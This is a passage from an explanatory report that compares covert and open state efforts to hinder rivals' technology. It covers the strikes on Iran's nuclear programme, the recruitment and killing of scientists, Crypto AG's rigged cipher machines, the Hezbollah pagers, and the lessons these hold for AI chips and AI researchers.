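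The United States defended the strikes as collective self-defence, meaning that it was helping Israel defend itself. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025), which gave the official justification, also cited "vital United States interests in eliminating Iran's nuclear programme". Iran called the American strikes aggression and replied that the UN Charter allows self-defence only if an armed attack occurs. The reference to eliminating the programme weakened the American case because a nuclear programme is not an armed attack, although Iran and Israel were already exchanging fire when the United States struck. Iran also claimed self-defence after firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar on 23 June, according to Iran International's *Iran tells UN its strike on US base in Qatar was defensive* (2025).

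*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. The bombing did far more physical damage than Stuxnet, but estimates of the delay it caused covered almost the same range as those for Stuxnet. Pentagon officials estimated about two years, while the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own intelligence service, estimated a few months in an early assessment that was leaked.

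The gap again depends on what people measure. Replacing three enrichment plants could take years. But Iran already had uranium enriched to 60 percent, and if that survived, a small hidden plant might be enough to finish enriching it.

Such a plant may exist. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing that day and the visit never happened. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

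Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the strikes. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites, but Iran has not let them into the bombed ones. For most of the covert phase, inspectors could see how many centrifuges Iran was running at Natanz and how much enriched uranium they produced. The open bombing ended that access, so estimates of the delay since June 2025 depend much more on intelligence and guesswork.

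### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. American aims included destroying Iran's missiles and navy and ensuring that it "will never have nuclear weapons", according to a State Department legal statement, which the Jewish Virtual Library reposted as *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026).

American officials offered two legal arguments. In a letter to the Security Council on 10 March, they said the attacks were necessary and proportionate self-defence of both the United States and Israel, as McBrien (2026) reported in *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC*. In the same letter, the United States (2026) called its June 2025 strikes "crippling" but still cited a threat from the nuclear programme, and said Iran had refused to negotiate in good faith. In April the State Department's legal adviser made the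 second argument, that the war was only the "latest round" of an existing armed conflict.

An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, called this later argument "legally unpersuasive and analytically confused". If governments accepted it, one round of fighting could help justify another long after the first had ended. By contrast, the United States did not have to give the Security Council a legal defence of Stuxnet, because no American official admitted that the worm was American.

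Iran responded on a much larger scale than in 2025. It closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the world's oil, and fired missiles and drones at Israel and several Arab countries. Iran said it was targeting American bases and interests, but the Arab governments reported hits on homes, airports and energy sites. Iranian drones also struck data centres.

In June the two sides reached a preliminary agreement that called on Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium in return for a sanctions waiver, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). But by late July American forces were striking Iran again, and American intelligence analysts described an indefinite limbo between peace and war, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). In November American and Iranian officials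 were negotiating quietly to avoid another major round of fighting.

### What remains of the programme

The IAEA's assessment of Iran's nuclear programme had barely changed after the first three months of the 2026 war, according to Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026). This doesn't rule out damage from the new strikes, because the main plants were already in ruins and inspectors could not visit them.

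The war did not destroy the programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). In November the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where it believes Iran keeps uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. Experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) say Iran may hold enough of the 60 percent material for up to ten bombs after further processing. Iran has not accounted for this stock since June 2025, and inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the three months before the IAEA board's November meeting.

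The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations in June 2026 and voted 23 to 3 in September to report it to the UN Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China, which can veto any action by the Council, voted against the referral. Iran's ambassador said the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". The United States and three European governments replied that the head of the IAEA saw no technical obstacle. Iran's president said Iran would accept inspections as part of a wider agreement, which suggests that it is using access to bargain.

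### Secret and open attack compared

Bombing was much faster than sabotage. Stuxnet broke about a thousand centrifuges and operated for about three years before it was exposed, while the American part of the June 2025 attack took less than half an hour. But the open campaign also involved secret work. The American strike needed years of secret preparation, including detailed study of Fordow, and Israel's intelligence service, the Mossad, took part in the opening attacks.

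Neither sabotage nor bombing reliably eliminated Iran's expertise or hidden material. Its engineers still knew how to build centrifuges, and much of the enriched uranium may have survived in the tunnels. An AI developer could protect its work more easily than Iran could, because it can copy a finished model to another site in hours, whereas Iran had to move heavy containers that satellites might see.

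The sabotage and the bombing differed most in the retaliation that followed. In the years after Stuxnet, American officials blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Iran denied responsibility, and nobody has shown that the worm was the motive. The cyberattacks were expensive but minor compared with the missile strikes and closed strait that followed the bombing.

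Secrecy may explain part of this difference. In 2021 Iran was confident that Israel had attacked Natanz, but it responded by raising enrichment rather than firing missiles. This fits Austin Carson's argument that rivals can hold back more easily when nobody openly admits an attack. But the covert attacks also did much less damage and killed far fewer people than the bombing. A worm that had destroyed all three enrichment plants might have provoked a war even if no government had claimed responsibility.

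The effect on Iran's intentions is harder to judge, because outsiders cannot see what its leaders have decided, but neither the sabotage nor the bombing seems to have made Iran want the programme much less. After Stuxnet, Iran installed more centrifuges and enriched to higher levels, but in 2015 it accepted strict limits. Since the bombing it has kept inspectors out of the damaged sites and refused to send its uranium abroad. In July 2026 American analysts thought that further strikes were unlikely to soften its negotiating position. Iran's case for building a weapon may be growing, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026). However, Iran pledged in June not to build one, and there is no public evidence that it has decided to.

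The comparison has a serious weakness, because Iran's nuclear programme and the risks of attacking it changed between the two phases. In 2009 Natanz was a young plant that produced low-enriched uranium under regular inspection. By 2025 Iran had better centrifuges, uranium enriched to 60 percent, and engineers who had spent years repairing damage from sabotage. The early attacks may have taught them how to recover from the later ones. Israel had also weakened Iran's air defences and Iran's ally Hezbollah in 2024, which made bombing less dangerous for Israel than it would have been when Stuxnet was active.

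Earlier sabotage may have helped cause the open attacks, if the 2021 explosion pushed Iran towards enriching uranium to 60 percent and the resulting stock alarmed Israel and the United States. It may equally have postponed them by several years. Iraq's nuclear programme went through the same sequence. Israel reportedly planted explosives on a reactor core bound for Iraq while it was in a French port in the 1970s, then openly bombed the reactor in 1981. In both cases, foreign governments turned to bombing after sabotage had failed to end the programme.

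## Luring away scientists: rocket engineers, nuclear physicists and AI researchers

Iran's engineers kept their expertise after the Stuxnet worm and the bombing of Natanz. A government that wants to deprive a rival of such expertise, or gain it for itself, has to target the people who have it. It can offer them better jobs, hire them secretly, frighten them or kill them.

A state that lures away a rival's scientist gains what that person knows, but the rival loses much only if nobody else can do the work. So it is usually easier to learn from a rival's experts than to cripple the rival by removing them.

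### German specialists after 1945

Between 1945 and 1959, the United States recruited more than 1,600 German scientists, engineers and technicians through Operation Paperclip. They came on contracts, and many later became citizens. More than a hundred had worked under Wernher von Braun on the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile.

The War Department announced in October 1945 that German scientists were coming to the United States, but officials hid some recruits' pasts. President Truman had barred anyone who had been more than a nominal Nazi, so military intelligence officers rewrote files to get around his order. Von Braun had been an SS officer, and concentration camp prisoners had built his rockets. As with Track II in Chile, officials deceived other parts of their own government.

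Some specialists did not have a free choice. In June 1945 American troops moved specialists and their families out of Thuringia and Saxony at short notice, before handing those regions to the Soviet Union. Britain listed 1,500 people to remove from Germany "whether they like it or not", mainly to keep them from the Soviets.

The Soviet Union also began by hiring. From July 1945 its officers employed German engineers at an institute in Thuringia to reconstruct the V-2, and some took the work because they could stay in Germany. Then, early on 22 October 1946, in Operation Osoaviakhim, soldiers and secret police rounded up more than 2,500 specialists and about 4,000 relatives and put them on trains to the Soviet Union. The Soviets had prepared the operation in secret, but they could not hide the removal of more than 6,000 people.

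The deported rocket engineers helped the Soviets master the V-2 and start producing a copy. After 1947 Soviet engineers made little use of them. Most went home in the 1950s, and British and American intelligence officers questioned them there about what they had seen. Von Braun's team designed the Redstone missile and later the Saturn V moon rocket. A modified Redstone launched the first American satellite in 1958.

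The Americans clearly got more from their German rocket engineers than the Soviets did, but this does not prove that contracts work better than deportation, because the Soviet Union had excellent rocket engineers of its own and deliberately kept the Germans away from those engineers' work. It launched the first satellite in 1957 without much German help.

Knowledge also spread in ways that neither government controlled. The Soviets put Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, to work on enriching uranium, and he helped develop an efficient centrifuge. They released him in 1956 and kept his notes, but he rebuilt the machine from memory at the University of Virginia. Engineers in Western Europe improved the design, and Abdul Qadeer Khan took plans from the Netherlands to Pakistan. His network sold the technology to Iran, where Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Natanz that were derived from Zippe's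 design.

### Israel and the rocket engineers in Egypt

In July 1962 Egypt test-fired rockets that President Gamal Abdel Nasser said could reach any target south of Beirut, which included all of Israel. Nasser did not want to depend on the West or the Soviet Union for missiles, so he had hired German and Austrian engineers, some of them veterans of the V-2, to work at a military site called Factory 333. The launch surprised the Mossad, and its director, Isser Harel, began a campaign to frighten the engineers away.

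In September 1962 Heinz Krug, who ran a Munich company that supplied the project, disappeared. The Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman later reported that Mossad agents had kidnapped and killed Krug. In November a parcel bomb meant for Wolfgang Pilz, a leading rocket engineer, badly injured his secretary, and another killed five Egyptians at Factory 333. In February 1963 a gunman attacked the guidance expert Hans Kleinwächter, who escaped unhurt, in southern Germany.

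The campaign collapsed because of a threat. In Basel on 2 March 1963, an Israeli agent, Joseph Ben-Gal, and Otto Joklik, an Austrian who had worked on the Egyptian project before changing sides, met the daughter of another guidance expert, Paul Goercke. They told her that her father would be in danger unless he left Egypt. She had already told the police, who were watching, and Swiss officers arrested both men that day. A Swiss court gave them short prison sentences.

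The arrests came at a bad time for Israel, which was secretly receiving weapons from West Germany and wanted more. Harel responded with a press campaign about German scientists building terrible weapons for Egypt. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion, who feared losing West German support, demanded Harel's resignation, and Harel left that month. His successor, Meir Amit, thought Harel had exaggerated the danger, because the rockets had no reliable guidance system.

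Israel then relied more on diplomacy. West German officials helped the engineers find well-paid jobs at home, though West Germany did not forbid its citizens to work in Egypt. Some accounts say this had drawn the engineers away by the end of 1963, while others say Pilz stayed until 1965. The project never produced an accurate long-range missile, and Egypt bought Soviet missiles instead.

Few of the engineers seem to have left during the months of bombs and threats, but many left once they had job offers elsewhere. That suggests the offers mattered more than the violence. But fear probably made the offers more attractive, and the scandal in Basel helped push the West German government to act. The project was also short of money and struggling with rocket guidance, so some engineers might have gone home anyway. The job offers still did less harm than the violent campaign, which killed five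 factory workers and led the head of Israel's intelligence service to resign.

### Recruiting and killing Iranian scientists

In 2005 the CIA began a programme to persuade Iranian nuclear experts and officials to defect, according to a 2007 *Los Angeles Times* report. The programme, which officers called the Brain Drain, was meant to produce intelligence and weaken Iran's nuclear programme. In its first two years it reportedly brought out fewer than six significant people, none of whom could give a full picture of Iran's nuclear work. The journalist Daniel Golden reported in 2017 that the CIA had also secretly paid for academic conferences abroad so that its officers could approach Iranian scientists away from home.

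The best-known case is that of Shahram Amiri, an Iranian nuclear scientist who vanished on a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia in 2009 and turned up in the United States. In one video he said American and Saudi agents had kidnapped him, and in another he said he was studying in the United States freely. American officials said he had come willingly and the CIA had paid him for information. He went back to Iran in 2010, where officials first welcomed him as a hero and then imprisoned him. In 2016 Iran executed him for spying.

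Attackers killed four Iranian scientists between January 2010 and January 2012, mostly with bombs in Tehran. Iran blamed Israel and the United States. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, categorically denied any American involvement, while Israel neither confirmed nor denied its own. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Israel had named as the head of a secret weapons programme, was shot dead in November 2020, and Iran again blamed Israel. In June 2025 Israel publicly acknowledged that it was killing nuclear scientists as part of its air campaign. An Israeli ambassador said that at least 14 had died.

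The covert killings did not stop Iran's nuclear programme. Fereydoon Abbasi survived a bomb in November 2010, and within three months he was running the country's atomic energy agency. The killings may still have slowed work by frightening people and forcing managers to spend time on guards and vetting, but nobody outside Iran has measured this.

Recruiting scientists and killing them can also interfere with each other. A scientist who fears assassination may be more willing to defect, but each killing gave Iran more reason to watch its scientists and restrict their travel. Iran could also portray anyone who dealt with foreigners as an accomplice to murder.

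The engineers in Egypt were a few foreigners with skills Egypt lacked, and they could go home to good jobs without betraying their country. Iran had trained many of its own specialists, so colleagues could replace those who died, and a defector risked never seeing his family again. Removing people is therefore most likely to work when a project depends on a handful of outsiders. Iraq's project to build an enormous gun depended on one, the Canadian artillery designer Gerald Bull. Unknown attackers shot him dead in Brussels in March 1990. Many people suspect Israel, though nobody has proved it. The project collapsed, but his death was not the only cause, since British customs officers seized parts of the barrel within weeks.

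### Open and hidden recruitment for chips

Recruiting foreign scientists openly is lawful and common. Universities and companies advertise jobs, governments offer visas and research grants, and scientists can compare offers. A country that loses people this way may resent it, but nobody has coerced it, so the rule against intervention does not apply.

In hidden sponsorship, the state or company behind an offer conceals its role from the recruit, the old employer or the authorities. Whether that is illegal depends on local law. Threatening someone is illegal in most countries, and so is stealing documents, whoever pays for it. One person can be involved in several of these practices at once, so governments and companies often disagree about what happened.

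Only the Dutch company ASML makes commercial machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the smallest circuits on chips, and it has never sold one to China. According to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), former ASML engineers secretly built a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. It could produce the light by early 2025 but had not made a working chip by December. The Chinese government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

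One veteran engineer received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus. At work, he recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using false names. Reuters attributes these details to people who asked for anonymity. Chinese authorities and Huawei, the electronics company that reportedly coordinates the work, did not respond to its questions.

Part of the recruitment was public. Government documents show that from 2019 China offered chip experts working abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. One Chinese research institute advertised "uncapped" salaries on its website. But China hid the presence of some recruits and what they were building.

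The sources told Reuters that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans, which makes this one of the clearer cases in which recruitment gave a state something export controls were supposed to deny it. But the project also needed parts from older machines, some bought through intermediaries, and about a hundred young graduates who took components apart and reassembled them. It still lacked mirrors and lenses as good as those ASML gets from the German company Zeiss. ASML took nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to commercially available chips.

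Taiwan has treated hidden recruitment as a crime in its own right. Its law requires Chinese companies to get permission before doing business on the island, including hiring. In 2021 investigators searched two firms that they said the Chinese chip designer Bitmain had set up to hire Taiwanese engineers, including for AI work. In January 2026 prosecutors charged two Taiwanese citizens with helping the Chinese phone maker OnePlus hire more than 70 engineers through a company with a different name, and sought the arrest of OnePlus's chief executive. OnePlus said its operations were continuing normally.

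These cases are easier to bring than espionage cases because prosecutors need to show only who owned or controlled the employer, not that anyone stole a secret or that the Chinese government gave an order. The law also applies to companies that just wanted good engineers, so a conviction would be weak evidence of Beijing's involvement.

### AI researchers as a national asset

AI researchers already move between countries and companies in large numbers. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. In 2025 Meta openly tried to hire researchers from rival AI companies, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million. OpenAI lost several well-known people but remained a leading developer.

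A foreign state probably could not cripple a large AI company by hiring away a few of its staff, because it would have to outbid some of the richest companies in the world, and the colleagues who stayed would know most of what those who left knew. A small team with one unusual method is more vulnerable, and a state that only wants to learn the method needs just one well-placed person.

Chinese authorities have tried to make their researchers harder to reach. In early 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The officials worried that travellers might reveal secrets or that the United States might detain them. The news site The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, had to hand in their passports.

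Such limits make recruitment and accidental disclosure less likely, but they don't stop recruiters from approaching researchers inside China or online. They also cut researchers off from colleagues abroad and may discourage Chinese scientists overseas from coming home.

A country can also lose scientists by treating them with suspicion. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the American Jet Propulsion Laboratory, questioned von Braun in Germany for the US military in 1945. Five years later, American officials accused Qian of communist ties, which he denied, and withdrew his security clearance. They kept him under partial house arrest before letting him leave for China in 1955 as part of an exchange for American prisoners. China had wanted him back, but he left mainly because of how American officials had treated him. He went on to lead China's missile programme.

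### The Ding case

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, stole more than two thousand pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he also secretly discussed becoming chief technology officer of one technology company in China and founded another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

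Google did not learn about Ding's company until late December 2023, about 19 months after the first upload. By then he had presented the company to investors in Beijing. Prosecutors said in their 2024 indictment that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at an American office while he was in China, so that he seemed to be at work.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charges required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out those seven counts because there was too little evidence of this, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial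 Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Prosecutors did have some evidence that Ding was connected to the Chinese state. He had applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai and written that he wanted to help China's computing infrastructure match the international level. Prosecutors also said he meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government. But applying to a talent plan does not necessarily mean working on the government's orders. A state can use such a plan to attract people without choosing them in advance or telling them to steal anything, and some applicants may bring stolen material on their own initiative.

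Ding received a 12-month sentence. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned his company, the start-up programme that had funded it and three related Chinese firms. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, as ABC News reported in *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

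The sanctions did not depend on the espionage counts. The State Department accused Ding's company of knowingly taking part in, or benefiting from, the theft of trade secrets, and did not have to prove this to a jury. Governments can act on much weaker evidence of foreign involvement than a criminal court will accept, which makes it easier to punish the wrong people.

### Surveillance in Silicon Valley

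In November 2026 American prosecutors charged a Russian national, Igor D'iu, with acting as an agent of a foreign government and stalking employees of a Silicon Valley technology and defence company. According to the US Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026), he entered the country illegally that summer after co-conspirators recruited him over the messaging service Telegram. An FBI official said the Russian government had directed and paid him, and the local US attorney said that government chose the company for helping Ukraine. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

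The indictment does not name the company, but *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) identifies it as Palantir, whose data-analysis and AI software Ukraine uses in the war. According to the court papers, D'iu's handlers sent him employee profiles that listed relatives, home addresses and "strengths and weaknesses". He allegedly photographed laptop screens in cafés near the office and posed as a delivery driver to check who lived at certain addresses.

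One employee noticed a car following her for nearly 30 miles, called the emergency number and found a police patrol car. D'iu told the police he had wanted to ask her on a date. According to investigators, he later said his handlers had said he was working for "the Motherland".

The purpose is still unclear. If the handlers only wanted information, this was a clandestine operation, and it failed when the employee saw the car. If they meant to frighten staff into leaving, as the Justice Department's references to intimidation and harassment suggest, it was covert action. The profiles could have served either purpose, or helped the handlers recruit or blackmail employees later. The court papers do not show whether the handlers obtained any employee data.

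Like the Israeli threat in Basel, this operation came to light because a frightened person went to the police. The target of a threat has to know about it, and can then report it. A generous job offer is much less likely to be reported, since a person who turns it down may not think it worth mentioning.

According to The New York Times (2026), American officials also allege that Chinese intelligence recruited a former executive of Megaspeed, a chip-leasing firm, who knew Nvidia's then chief executive. President Trump has questioned whether the former executive was a spy. Megaspeed says this person left in August 2025. Neither the former executive nor the Chinese Embassy responded to the newspaper.

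### Seeing a departure and proving who arranged it

An employer nearly always notices when a senior researcher leaves. Colleagues ask where the person has gone, and scientists who want a career eventually publish papers, file patents or speak at conferences. Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, now leads a team in Shanghai that filed eight publicly available patents on light sources in 18 months.

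Recruiters can avoid suspicion by choosing people whose departure looks normal. The Shenzhen project favoured engineers who had recently retired, so ASML saw only ordinary retirements. European privacy law also limits how far the company can track former staff. Inside the building, the engineers used false names to hide their identities from other workers. The project still became public, because employing many people gives reporters many possible sources.

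Showing that a foreign state arranged a departure is much harder. Researchers move for money, family or more interesting work, or because they feel unwelcome, and these reasons are often real even when a government is involved. The offer may come from a private company that shares its government's aims without taking its orders. The recruit may not know who is ultimately paying, and so could not tell investigators.

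Prosecutors who charge only the theft can sometimes avoid having to prove a foreign government's involvement. In February 2026 prosecutors accused three Silicon Valley engineers of stealing trade secrets from Google and other companies and moving confidential data to locations including Iran, according to the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. The announced charges were conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and obstruction of justice, none of which requires proof that the Iranian government was involved.

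## Equipment altered before delivery: Crypto AG, the Hezbollah pagers and AI chips

A state that approaches a rival's scientists risks being reported to the police. It can avoid that risk by altering equipment before the rival buys it. Rovner and colleagues point out that long supply chains let saboteurs do this in neutral or friendly countries instead of hostile territory.

In the 1980s, the CIA supplied Soviet buyers with altered goods that were meant to break down. Cipher machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG worked for decades, but American intelligence could read the messages they encrypted.

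### Crypto AG's hidden owners

Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company. Most of the details come from an internal CIA history and a German one, which journalists obtained and described in 2020. The Daily Herald republished the Washington Post's account as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. Both histories came from people who were proud of the operation, but the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel) accepted the CIA history as authentic in its report *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), though it found mistakes about Switzerland.

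The company's founder, Boris Hagelin, had made a fortune selling cipher machines to the US Army in the Second World War. Over dinner in Washington in 1951, he agreed to sell his best models only to countries the United States approved. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, American officials kept rejecting a formal deal in those years, but Hagelin behaved as if he had one. The CIA began paying him under a "licensing agreement" in 1960. In 1967 the company launched an electronic machine with inner workings designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking service.

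The two intelligence services bought Crypto AG in June 1970 for about $5.75 million. A Liechtenstein law firm hid their names behind shell companies and bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds them and need no registered owner. Hagelin had used the same firm and kind of shares since the early 1950s to reduce his taxes. Only one member of the new board knew about the CIA's involvement.

A cipher machine scrambles a message with a stream of characters that should look random. The NSA's version of this stream looked random but repeated itself often enough for powerful computers to find the pattern, which at times cut months of code-breaking to seconds. The machines sent nothing to the NSA, which still had to intercept each message, so a customer watching the machine would have noticed nothing odd.

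At times, including in the 1980s, messages encrypted on Crypto AG's machines made up roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. American analysts could read 80 to 90 percent of Iran's traffic. According to the National Security Archive (2020), South American dictatorships used the machines during Operation Condor, their joint campaign to hunt down and kill opponents. This raises the question of what American officials knew about the killings. The Soviet Union and China, the main American adversaries, never bought from the company because they suspected it had ties to the West.

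The BND left in 1993 because it feared exposure. The CIA bought its share for $17 million and continued the operation until 2018. It was mainly clandestine, since it depended on customers believing that nothing was wrong with the equipment.

### Warnings that customers ignored

After losing the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, Argentina suspected that its Crypto AG machines had exposed its secrets. The company sent its scientific adviser, who was working for the intelligence services, to Buenos Aires. He blamed an older voice scrambler and said the main product was unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying the company's equipment.

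In 1986 President Reagan described messages between Libya and its East Berlin embassy about the bombing of a disco, making it clear that Americans could read them. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines. In 1992 it arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Buehler, who knew nothing about the rigging, and held him for nine months until the company paid $1 million, which the BND secretly supplied. Buehler then told Swiss reporters about his suspicions, and in 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* described the NSA's dealings with the company. At least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran resumed buying almost at once.

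Some governments never got around to replacing the machines. Changing supplier might not have helped, because the CIA secretly bought a second encryption company and supported a third. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates parts of the Swiss committee's findings, a fact sheet shown to the committee in 2007 said that many manufacturers built weaknesses into equipment for some customers.

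Crypto AG's own engineers came much closer than its customers to discovering that the machines were rigged. Two of them worked out that they could break one model by comparing only 100 characters of scrambled text with the original message. Another, Peter Frutiger, apparently fixed the weakness in Syria's machines without permission. The company fired him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. The rigged designs had to pass ordinary statistical tests, and the flaw had to look like human error if anyone found it. People who could study the design were much more likely to find the flaw than people who could only test the machine.

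Other governments found out and said nothing, and they gained more by listening than they would have by warning the victims. Swiss intelligence learned who owned Crypto AG in 1993, hid this from Swiss ministers, and later used the weakness in the machines to read foreign messages with American consent. Swiss police investigated in 1994 and 1995 but could not identify the owners. Denmark, Sweden, the Netherlands and France also exploited the weak machines through an alliance with Germany.

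The Swiss committee believed that Crypto AG had never sold weak machines to the Swiss government. It credited this partly to officials' ability to inspect the machines and influence their design, which it thought possible only with a domestic manufacturer. But buying from a domestic manufacturer did not remove the need for inspection, since another Swiss firm did sell weak equipment to federal agencies. The broadcaster SRF identified the firm as Omnisec and said that the Swiss secret services were among its customers.

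### The pagers of September 2024

On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese armed group, exploded at nearly the same moment. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed nearly 40 people, according to Business Recorder's *Israel PM says okayed Lebanon pager attacks* (2024), and injured thousands. Some devices went off in supermarkets and at funerals.

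Hezbollah had turned to old-fashioned technology because it feared hacking and eavesdropping. Few companies still supplied that technology, which Rovner and colleagues think gave Israel its opportunity. A former Mossad agent told CBS News that work on the pagers began in 2022. The Mossad had already rigged walkie-talkies, but fighters would wear those only in battle, and the agency wanted a device they carried all the time.

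The agents used shell companies, including one in Hungary, to trick the Taiwanese manufacturer Gold Apollo into working with them. They also placed false advertisements on YouTube praising the bulkier model they needed Hezbollah to buy, according to Fortune (2024). Hezbollah checked the pagers and was still handing them out hours before the attack.

The Mossad wanted people to see the result, and one of the former agents said the aim was to send a message. The CIA kept its access to Crypto AG's customers for 48 years by doing nothing they could notice, while Israel gave up its access in two days. In return, Israel wrecked Hezbollah's communications shortly before invading Lebanon, but it could not control who was standing near each device.

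Secrecy mattered much less after the pagers exploded than before. Hezbollah blamed Israel immediately. The Israeli military at first declined to comment, according to Business Day's *Pager attacks on Hezbollah approved by Netanyahu* (2024). In November Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office confirmed that he had approved the operation. DW's *Israel's PM acknowledges approval of Hezbollah pager attack* (2024) calls this the first explicit Israeli claim of responsibility. Three months later Netanyahu gave President Trump a golden pager.

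### Open controls on chips and materials

Governments apply most of the pressure on AI equipment openly. The United States publishes its rules on exporting advanced AI chips to China. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip the American company Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier limits, and reversed the decision in July. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Senate Democrats were still pressing him over chip controls when he met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

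China controls materials that manufacturers of electronics and weapons need. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earth metals and the magnets that contain them. In October it announced much broader rules, some of which covered goods that foreign companies made with small amounts of Chinese material. After Trump and Xi met later that month, China suspended the broader rules for a year but kept the April licences. The United States suspended a rule that had extended its own restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

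The two governments could make this exchange because each knew what the other was doing and could check whether it stopped. A government cannot easily offer to end sabotage it has never admitted. Open controls also carry less legal risk, as the Nicaragua judgment on the American embargo suggests. But buyers then know exactly what they cannot have, and some turn to smugglers.

### Megaspeed and the hidden trackers

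The Singapore chip-leasing firm Megaspeed bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 whether the firm had broken export controls, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company's site and interviewed its chief executive.

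Accounts differ on what happened next. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the Commerce inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. The joint statement says that the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation after the inspection. No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of 11 November 2026, according to *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026).

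Megaspeed has said it follows American export rules, and Nvidia has said its own inquiry gave it no reason to think anyone had diverted the chips. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations in server purchases. It says the investigation is unrelated to espionage, according to Greenwood and Cameron (2026), in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*. The allegation that Chinese intelligence recruited a former Megaspeed executive is separate, and evidence for either allegation would not prove the other.

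Prosecutors have taken other smuggling cases further. They have charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to the joint statement. In one March 2026 case, prosecutors accused three people of illegally sending China $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026), relaying an NBC report.

Like the Soviet buyers of the 1980s, buyers of smuggled AI servers depend on middlemen, and investigators who identify a middleman can reach a server before the final buyer does. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities were hiding location trackers in some shipments of AI servers. According to The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), Reuters had two sources with direct knowledge, who said the authorities put trackers only in shipments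 already under investigation.

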